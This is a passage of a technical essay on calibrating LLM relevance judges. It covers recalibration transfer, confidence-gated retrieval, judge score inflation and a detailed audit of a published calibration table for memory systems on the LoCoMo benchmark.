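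| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Recalibrating with 16 labels from the target task improved the scores more than using 24 labels from a different task. But the original scores were so bad that almost any method that made them less extreme helped. Their average Brier score was 0.414, while a judge that gave 0.5 to everything would have had 0.25. The best method in the table lowered the average to about 0.243, barely better than always giving 0.5.

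Calibration maps fitted on another task did worse with better judges. For four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose original Brier score was 0.299, Platt scaling from another task worsened the score in 55% of transfers, while using 16 labels from the new task improved it by 0.118 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. A Platt map from another task worsened its score by 0.052, and a map from the new task improved it by the same amount. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only one model, and each transfer had just 24 test items, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

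Unlabelled data cannot, in general, replace labels from the new task. Suppose a judge gives the same score to every case on a new task, and the true rate is either 25% or 75%. Without labels, the two situations look identical, so any method must give the same probability in both. That probability will be off by 25 percentage points or more in at least one of them.

Recalibration can work less well on new data, even when that data looks similar to the data used for fitting. Khan and Misri fitted one temperature per question group and tested on an evaluation set they had kept entirely out of the fitting. Average ECE fell from 0.143 to only 0.099, compared with 0.073 when they split the items at random. A retrieval team can run a similar check by leaving out one document collection at a time, or by fitting on older queries and testing on newer ones.

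### Using a map after more searches

A system that searches again when confidence is low needs its scores to be right after every search. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) tested this with three models on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two question sets that require combining facts. Each model answered every question and stated its confidence four times, first with no evidence and then after each of three fixed batches of passages. Chhikara fitted an isotonic map to the answers given without evidence and applied it at all four stages. The scores were compared with whether another model graded the answer correct, so they concern answers rather than retrieval itself.

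The table shows the ECE on test questions before and after applying the map.

| Batches of evidence | Mistral Small 4 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.442 → 0.025 | 0.277 → 0.025 | 0.255 → 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.274 → 0.181 | 0.122 → 0.095 | 0.220 → 0.055 |
| 2 | 0.273 → 0.167 | 0.127 → 0.086 | 0.210 → 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.154 → 0.230 | 0.061 → 0.080 | 0.128 → 0.146 |

The map helped for the first two batches but did harm at the third. Mistral's high confidence was mostly unjustified when it had no evidence, so the fitted map cuts high scores sharply. After three batches, Mistral's confidence was at least 0.9 for 2,293 of 2,457 questions, and it was right on 79% of those. The map still lowered the average confidence on those 2,293 questions from 0.930 to 0.557.

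Chhikara then replayed the stored answers through a system that answers when confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise retrieves again, up to three times. Because the answers and evidence were identical in both runs, only the map could change the result. The map raised accuracy among accepted answers by 16 to 41 percentage points across all six combinations of model and data set. But the share of answers accepted fell by 5 to 92 points, and the system made one to nearly three more retrievals per question.

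For Mistral on MuSiQue, accuracy among accepted answers rose from 15.9% to 45.5%, but the system answered only 7.3% of questions instead of 99.7%. Correct answers fell from 15.9% of all questions to 3.3%. Whether this is worse depends on how much harm a mistake does. With the point values from the first section (1 for a good answer, −4 for a bad one), the system would lose 319 points per 100 questions without the map and 13 with it.

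The failed transfer did clearer harm on HotpotQA. After three batches, 83% of Mistral's answers were right, above the required 70%, but the system with the map accepted an answer on only 55.7% of questions. It earned 9 points per 100 questions, while retrieving three batches and always answering would have earned 15.

The obvious fix would be a separate calibration map for each depth, though Chhikara didn't test one. Even then, the scores wouldn't show whether another search is worthwhile. A calibrated 0.4 means the current answer is probably wrong, but the next batch may contain nothing useful. The experiment also guaranteed that the evidence included the relevant passages, which a real retriever can't do.

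### Relevance probabilities against human grades

A model advertised as calibrated still needs these checks. In September 2026, TypeSafe released Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option in a list instead of writing text, and promised that the probabilities were calibrated. In *Beyond Ranking*, Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared Jev's probabilities with human relevance grades on 2,786 pairs of queries and passages from the 2021 TREC Deep Learning track. They counted a passage as relevant if its grade was 2 or 3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

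Only 66% of the pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 were relevant. It scored 1,006 pairs at exactly 0 or 1, and 158 of those scores were wrong. The other six models in the study were overconfident too.

The researchers fitted a Platt curve on 2,257 pairs from the 2019 track and applied it unchanged to the 2021 data, which came from a new collection. Jev's Brier score fell from 0.213 to 0.147 and its ECE from 0.211 to 0.100. So a curve fitted on one year's data can still improve calibration on a different year and collection when the task and the grading stay the same.

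The same curve did worse on four collections from BEIR, a group of search benchmarks on varied subjects. Jev's average Brier score worsened from 0.197 to 0.214. It improved on news articles, barely changed on a second collection, and got worse on COVID-19 research and encyclopedia entries. The overall decline may be partly because the researchers counted a grade of 1 as relevant on BEIR, which raises the share of relevant passages. The curve was fitted under a stricter definition of relevance, which made it lower high scores.

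The wording of the question also matters. On the 2021 pairs, Jev's uncorrected Brier score was 0.322 with a simpler two-option question, compared with 0.213 with the original question. Fitting a separate curve for each wording reduced the scores to 0.156 and 0.147. A team that edits its judge's prompt should therefore refit the curve, even if the new prompt seems to mean the same thing.

### Overrated passages

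Some errors remain no matter how well the recalibration map fits. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from four small judges (3 to 8 billion parameters) with human grades from the 2019 and 2020 TREC tracks. When the judges chose between "relevant" and "not relevant", they rated 19% to 45% of passages higher than people did and only 2% to 11% of passages lower.

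Recalibration can correct for overly generous verdicts on average by lowering the probability assigned to a "relevant" verdict. But it can't separate the overly generous verdicts from the correct ones, because the judges' confidence was nearly the same for both. On the 2019 data, the average token probability of Qwen-3-8B's grade was 0.977 when it correctly called a passage relevant and 0.976 when it incorrectly did so, so any recalibration based on that probability would give the two groups almost the same value.

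To find out what misled the judges, the researchers added a sentence to the start of passages that both people and the judges had rated not relevant. When the sentence was the query itself, Gemma-3-4B gave most of these passages the top grade, although Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were fairly robust. When the sentence answered the query without using any of its words, most of the judges gave middling grades and rarely the top one. Shortening a passage also tended to lower its grade, even when a model had checked that the meaning was the same.

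Suppose the 24 misses at level 5 of the running example were passages that repeated the query's words without answering it. The lookup table would give them 0.88, the same as the 176 hits. If we then used the judge on a collection with twice as many such passages, the hit rate at level 5 would fall and 0.88 would be too high. Relabeling the grades can't separate these misses from the hits, because both have the same grade. A better judge could separate them, and so could a map that also takes word overlap or passage length as an input.

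## A published calibration table re-examined: judge scores on the LoCoMo memory benchmark

An appendix to Bering's paper on ZenBrain, a memory system for AI agents, has a table of Brier scores, ECEs and tail hit rates for an LLM judge. An earlier version presented the table as evidence that the judge's top score met a 95% target. Bering then audited the paper. Version 9, from October 2026, corrects the table's interpretation and adds figures that partly reverse it. Readers can check some of the claims from the published numbers, without the raw data.

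### The benchmark and the test

LoCoMo has 1,986 questions about ten long conversations, each between two people over many sessions. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) notes that the benchmark also lists the dialogue turns that support the answers. These turns serve as the gold evidence. Bering pooled the ten conversations into 5,882 "facts", or nearly 600 per conversation. *Mem0* (2025) reports about that many turns per conversation, so each fact is probably one turn.

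Four memory systems searched this pool: ZenBrain, Letta, Mem0 and A-Mem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read each question with the top facts and gave a whole-number score from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (clearly and completely supported). Bering divided the score by five and compared it with whether the search had found at least one gold fact. An earlier version described a rubric with five criteria, but version 9 states that the judge's prompt never had one.

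| System | Questions | Mean score | Brier score | ECE | Tail hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZenBrain | 1,986 | 0.380 | 0.239 | 0.208 | 0.958 |
| Letta | 1,885 | 0.376 | 0.171 | 0.110 | 0.892 |
| Mem0 | 1,986 | 0.382 | 0.214 | 0.161 | 0.953 |
| A-Mem | 1,986 | 0.218 | 0.088 | 0.050 | 0.902 |

The tail consists of questions with a normalised score of at least 0.95, which on this scale means a score of 5. Letta's row lacks 101 questions, about half of those in one conversation, because a connection error interrupted the judging.

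One judge produced all these scores by grading search results from four memory systems, so each row describes the judge's calibration on one system's results. Low calibration error doesn't mean the system retrieves well, since the judge's errors are smallest on A-Mem, which found gold facts least often. We can also learn little from the ZenBrain row about the architecture in the paper's title, because Bering tested a scoring class of about ninety lines instead.

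### Hits counted over the wrong number of facts

Bering computed the hits from saved search results, which held 20 facts per question for ZenBrain and Mem0 but only five for Letta and A-Mem. A gold fact at rank 15 therefore counted as a hit for ZenBrain but would have been missing from Letta's list. The earlier version acknowledged that this difference inflated ZenBrain's Brier score and ECE. But it claimed that the tail hit rate was "depth-insensitive" and based its main conclusion on that rate.

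The claim was wrong. When Bering recounted the hits at depth five, ZenBrain's tail hit rate dropped from 0.958 to 0.842, and Mem0's from 0.953 to 0.786. A-Mem now ranked first, followed by Letta, ZenBrain and Mem0.

The recount doesn't settle the ranking either. The judge read ten facts per question for ZenBrain and Mem0, so a fair test would count hits among those ten, not among five or 20. If they were the first ten of the saved 20, they include the first five, so the correct tail hit rate must lie between the rates that Bering gives for depths five and 20.

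| System | Facts the judge read | Facts counted in the table | Tail hit rate at the depth the judge read |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZenBrain | 10 | 20 | between 0.842 and 0.958 |
| Letta | 5 | 5 | 0.892 |
| Mem0 | 10 | 20 | between 0.786 and 0.953 |
| A-Mem | 5 | 5 | 0.902 |

ZenBrain and Mem0 could each rank first or last. Anyone with the judge files could determine their ranks by recounting the hits at depth ten, with no new model calls.

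Among the ZenBrain questions with a score of 5, 11.6% have their first gold fact between ranks 6 and 20. When that fact ranks 11th or lower, the judge gave its top score although it was shown no gold fact. The score may be a mistake, or the answer may be in a turn that the annotators didn't mark. In both cases, the published table counts the judge's confidence as correct because of a gold fact that the judge wasn't shown.

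Only the Letta and A-Mem rows compare the judge's scores with the facts it read. In both, a score of 5 was a hit about 90% of the time, so a reader who takes a 5 to mean certainty would be overconfident by about 10 percentage points. The one-point difference between the two hit rates is probably not meaningful. Given A-Mem's mean score of 0.218, at most 433 of its questions could have scored a 5, and even with 433, the 95% interval for its hit rate would be roughly 0.87 to 0.93.

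### Brier skill and the average gap

Bering gives hit rates of 0.58 for ZenBrain, 0.53 for Mem0 and 0.21 for A-Mem at the depths used in the table. The paper's main text gives 43.4% for Letta at depth five. These rates, together with the published Brier scores and means, are enough to compute the Brier skill and the signed gap. The results below are new calculations from rounded figures, not Bering's own, so the last digit is uncertain. Letta's row assumes that the 43.4% also holds for the 1,885 questions with a score.

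| System | Hit rate | Brier score of always stating the hit rate | Brier skill | Mean score minus hit rate | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZenBrain | 0.58 | 0.244 | 0.02 | −0.200 | 0.208 |
| Letta | 0.434 | 0.246 | 0.30 | −0.058 | 0.110 |
| Mem0 | 0.53 | 0.249 | 0.14 | −0.148 | 0.161 |
| A-Mem | 0.21 | 0.166 | 0.47 | +0.008 | 0.050 |

In all four rows, the ECE is at least as large as the gap between the means, as it must be. For ZenBrain and Mem0, that gap accounts for nearly all of the ECE (0.200 of 0.208 and 0.148 of 0.161). The judge's scores were too low almost everywhere, as one would expect if the hits include many facts that the judge never saw.

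The skill of 0.02 mostly reflects the mismatched depth. Without that mismatch, a skill this low would normally mean that the scores were hardly more useful than stating 0.58 for every question. Bering reports that at depth five ZenBrain's Brier score and ECE are no longer worse than Letta's, although the paper doesn't print the new values. ZenBrain's hit rate at depth five is 38.7%, so if its Brier score fell to about Letta's 0.171, its skill would be about 0.28, even though the judge's scores would be the same. The skill at depth ten is unknown and need not lie between 0.02 and 0.28.

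The hit rate at depth ten must lie between 0.387 and 0.58. Sonnet's mean score of 0.380 is below that range, so the judge was underconfident on average for ZenBrain, by about 1 to 20 percentage points. The same conclusion can't be drawn for Claude Opus 4.6, which graded the same results with a mean of 0.451, because that score is inside the range and could be too low or too high.

Depth explains only part of the difference between ZenBrain and A-Mem. Their published hit rates differ by 37 points. About 19 of those points come from counting 20 facts instead of five, and the other 18 remain when both systems are counted at five. According to version 9, A-Mem's advantage in Brier score and ECE also remains at equal depth. Part of its lower Brier score comes from its low hit rate, because always stating 0.21 would already give 0.166. But A-Mem also has the highest skill, possibly because its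 failed searches returned obviously irrelevant facts, which would be easy to grade.

### Bin centres, the score grid and the 95% target

Bering makes three remarks about the scores that a reader can test without any data.

The paper describes the six possible values (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1) as bin centres, but they are bin edges. Ten bins of equal width have centres at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on. The mistake is harmless here because the values are two bins apart, so no two share a bin. The published ECE therefore equals the by-level ECE, provided the software kept scores of exactly 0. That condition matters because 682 of the ZenBrain questions have a score of 0.

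The paper also says that the coarse grid "caps achievable ECE". If this means that six levels prevent a low ECE, it is wrong. Rounding well-calibrated probabilities to this grid adds at most 0.1 to ECE, and usually much less, and the judge's ECE on A-Mem's results was 0.050 on the same grid. ZenBrain's ECE of 0.208 is more than twice what rounding could produce. The earlier version used the grid to help explain why ZenBrain's errors were larger than Letta's and A-Mem's. Version 9 keeps the remark but notes that the grid is the same for every system and so can't explain a difference between them.

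The third remark is that ZenBrain's 0.958 is within a percentage point of a 95% target, but 0.95 is only a score threshold here, not the hit rate that calibration requires. The stated probability for questions scored 5 is 1, so their calibration gap is 4 points at depth 20 and 16 points at depth five.

An earlier version made the stronger claim that the 0.958 matched "the Bayesian-CI guarantee". ZenBrain attaches a probability and a nominal 95% interval to each stored fact. The table's "coverage" is a tail hit rate for another model's scores, so it can't test those intervals. Version 9 withdraws the claim and adds that the paper doesn't measure the calibration of ZenBrain's own probabilities.

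### How large the tail could be

Bering doesn't report how many questions have a score of 5 for ZenBrain, but the other figures limit the number. As in the running example, the overconfident levels contribute half the difference between the ECE and the signed gap, here (0.208 − 0.200)/2 = 0.004. Score 5 is one of these levels, and it contributes its share of the questions times its gap of 0.042. Its share is therefore at most 0.004/0.042, or about 10%.

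Rounding in the published figures could raise that limit to about 17%, or 335 questions. A hit rate of 0.958 would then mean 321 hits and 14 misses, with an exact 95% interval from 0.93 to 0.98. A smaller tail would have a wider interval. So even at the generous depth of 20, and with the largest tail the figures allow, the data don't establish that the true rate is at least 95%.

This interval also treats the questions as independent, but they come from only ten conversations. Bering acknowledges that the paper's comparisons between systems ignore this grouping too. If errors within a conversation had a correlation of 0.1, as errors within a document did in the earlier 50-document example, LoCoMo's 1,986 questions (about 199 per conversation) would carry as much information about the average error as 96 independent ones. ZenBrain's gap of −0.200 would still be clearly different from zero,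 with an interval of roughly −0.29 to −0.11, but Letta's gap of −0.058 would not.

The real correlation could be much smaller. Estimating it requires the judge's score for each question, and the LoCoMo judge files are private. Even with the files, ten conversations are few for a bootstrap that resamples whole conversations. According to *MemORAI* (2026), these ten are a subset of a larger LoCoMo benchmark, so a future test could use more conversations.

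Bering has published judged outputs for LongMemEval, the other benchmark in the paper. An outsider could build a calibration table from those, but its measure of success would be somewhat different, because a LongMemEval search normally counts as successful if it finds any turn from the right chat session, even one that doesn't contain the answer.

### Questions that have no answer

*ATANT v1.1* (2026) counts 446 LoCoMo questions, 22% of the total, for which the correct response is to refuse. All but two have an empty reference answer. *Mem0* excluded this category from its evaluation, but Bering's 1,986 questions include it.

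Bering's analysis of failed searches includes the question "What motivated Melanie to pursue counseling?" Bering's classifier labels it an entity swap, meaning that the question names the wrong person. Suppose the gold evidence for such a question is the turn about the right person. A search that finds this turn counts as a hit, but a careful judge will give it a low score because the turn isn't about Melanie. The judge will then look underconfident even though its low score is correct.

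If these questions have no gold evidence, they all count as misses instead. ZenBrain's hit rate on the other 1,540 questions would then be about 0.75 at depth 20, compared with 0.58 overall. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* counts 1,536 questions with usable evidence identifiers in its copy of LoCoMo. That is very close to 1,540, so the refusal questions probably either lacked identifiers or were missing from that copy. This count doesn't show how Bering's data file treats them.

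The answerable questions also have errors in their reference answers. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) found 99 across 1,540 questions (6.4%), and *LazyMem* (2026) found 19 in a set of 314 (about 6%). The retrieval judge's input doesn't include the reference answers, so these errors matter for calibration only where the annotators also marked the wrong turn as evidence. If even half of the errors came with wrong evidence labels, the effect would be noticeable at score 5, where only about one question in ten was a miss for Letta and A-Mem.

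The prompt also sets a stricter standard than the outcome, since a 5 requires complete support but a hit requires only one gold fact. Some LoCoMo questions combine facts from several sessions, as *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) describes, so some of the underconfidence would probably remain even after a recount at depth ten.

### The human check on 50 questions

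Bering also had a person grade ZenBrain's search results for 50 questions, ten from each of LoCoMo's five categories. The rater used the same scale as the judges and couldn't see their scores.

| Rater | Mean score (0 to 5) | Same score as the human | Rank correlation with the human (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.88 | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.08 | 10 of 50 | 0.245 (−0.048 to 0.510) |
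| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.88 | 4 of 50 | 0.135 (−0.144 to 0.400) |
| GPT-4o | 2.06 | 7 of 50 | 0.356 (0.060 to 0.611) |

Sonnet was much harsher than the human, which fits its underconfidence on ZenBrain's results. But Bering chose these questions because Sonnet and Opus disagreed about them, and their scores differed by at least two points on 49 of the 50. Opus's scores averaged 1.8 points higher than Sonnet's on this sample, while the difference over all of ZenBrain's questions was about 0.36 points. The sample therefore makes Sonnet look far more unusual than it is.

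Opus's mean score is exactly the same as the human's, but the two gave the same score to only four questions. Two judges can have equal means and still disagree on nearly every case, just as a judge can have a small signed gap and still make large errors at individual score levels. GPT-4o is the only judge whose correlation with the human is clearly above zero, and that correlation is weak.

The human read five facts per question and the judges read ten. Extra facts should usually help answer a question, so this difference probably doesn't explain why the human was more generous than Sonnet. Having only one human rater is a more serious limitation. Without a second person's grades, we can't tell whether the weak correlations come from the judges' errors, the rater's own inconsistency, or questions that are hard for anyone to grade. The saved file also omits the individual ratings, so even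 Bering can't recompute these comparisons from it.

The check doesn't test calibration, because the human graded how well the facts answered the question, while the outcome in the calibration table is whether a gold fact is present. A more useful check would use a random sample from each score level, and people would mark whether the ten facts the judge read contain the needed evidence. This would also reveal missing gold labels.

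### Columns for a table that readers can check

Most of the uncertainty above would disappear if the table had one row for each combination of memory system, conversation and judge score, with the following columns.

| Column | Use |
|---|---|
| Number of facts the judge read | Shows which depth the hits should use |
| Number of facts counted for a hit | Reveals a mismatch like the one Bering corrected |
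| Questions with this score | Gives the mean score, the size of the tail and the retained share |
| Hits among them | Gives the Brier score, by-level ECE, skill and tail hit rate |
| Refusal questions with this score, and hits among them | Lets readers remove these questions or analyse them separately |

Each system and conversation would also have a row for questions without a readable score, which would show gaps like Letta's 101 missing questions. The conversation column would allow intervals that account for the grouping of questions by conversation. With four systems, ten conversations, six scores and the extra row for missing scores, the table would have 280 rows. Publishing it would not require releasing the judge files, because it contains only counts.
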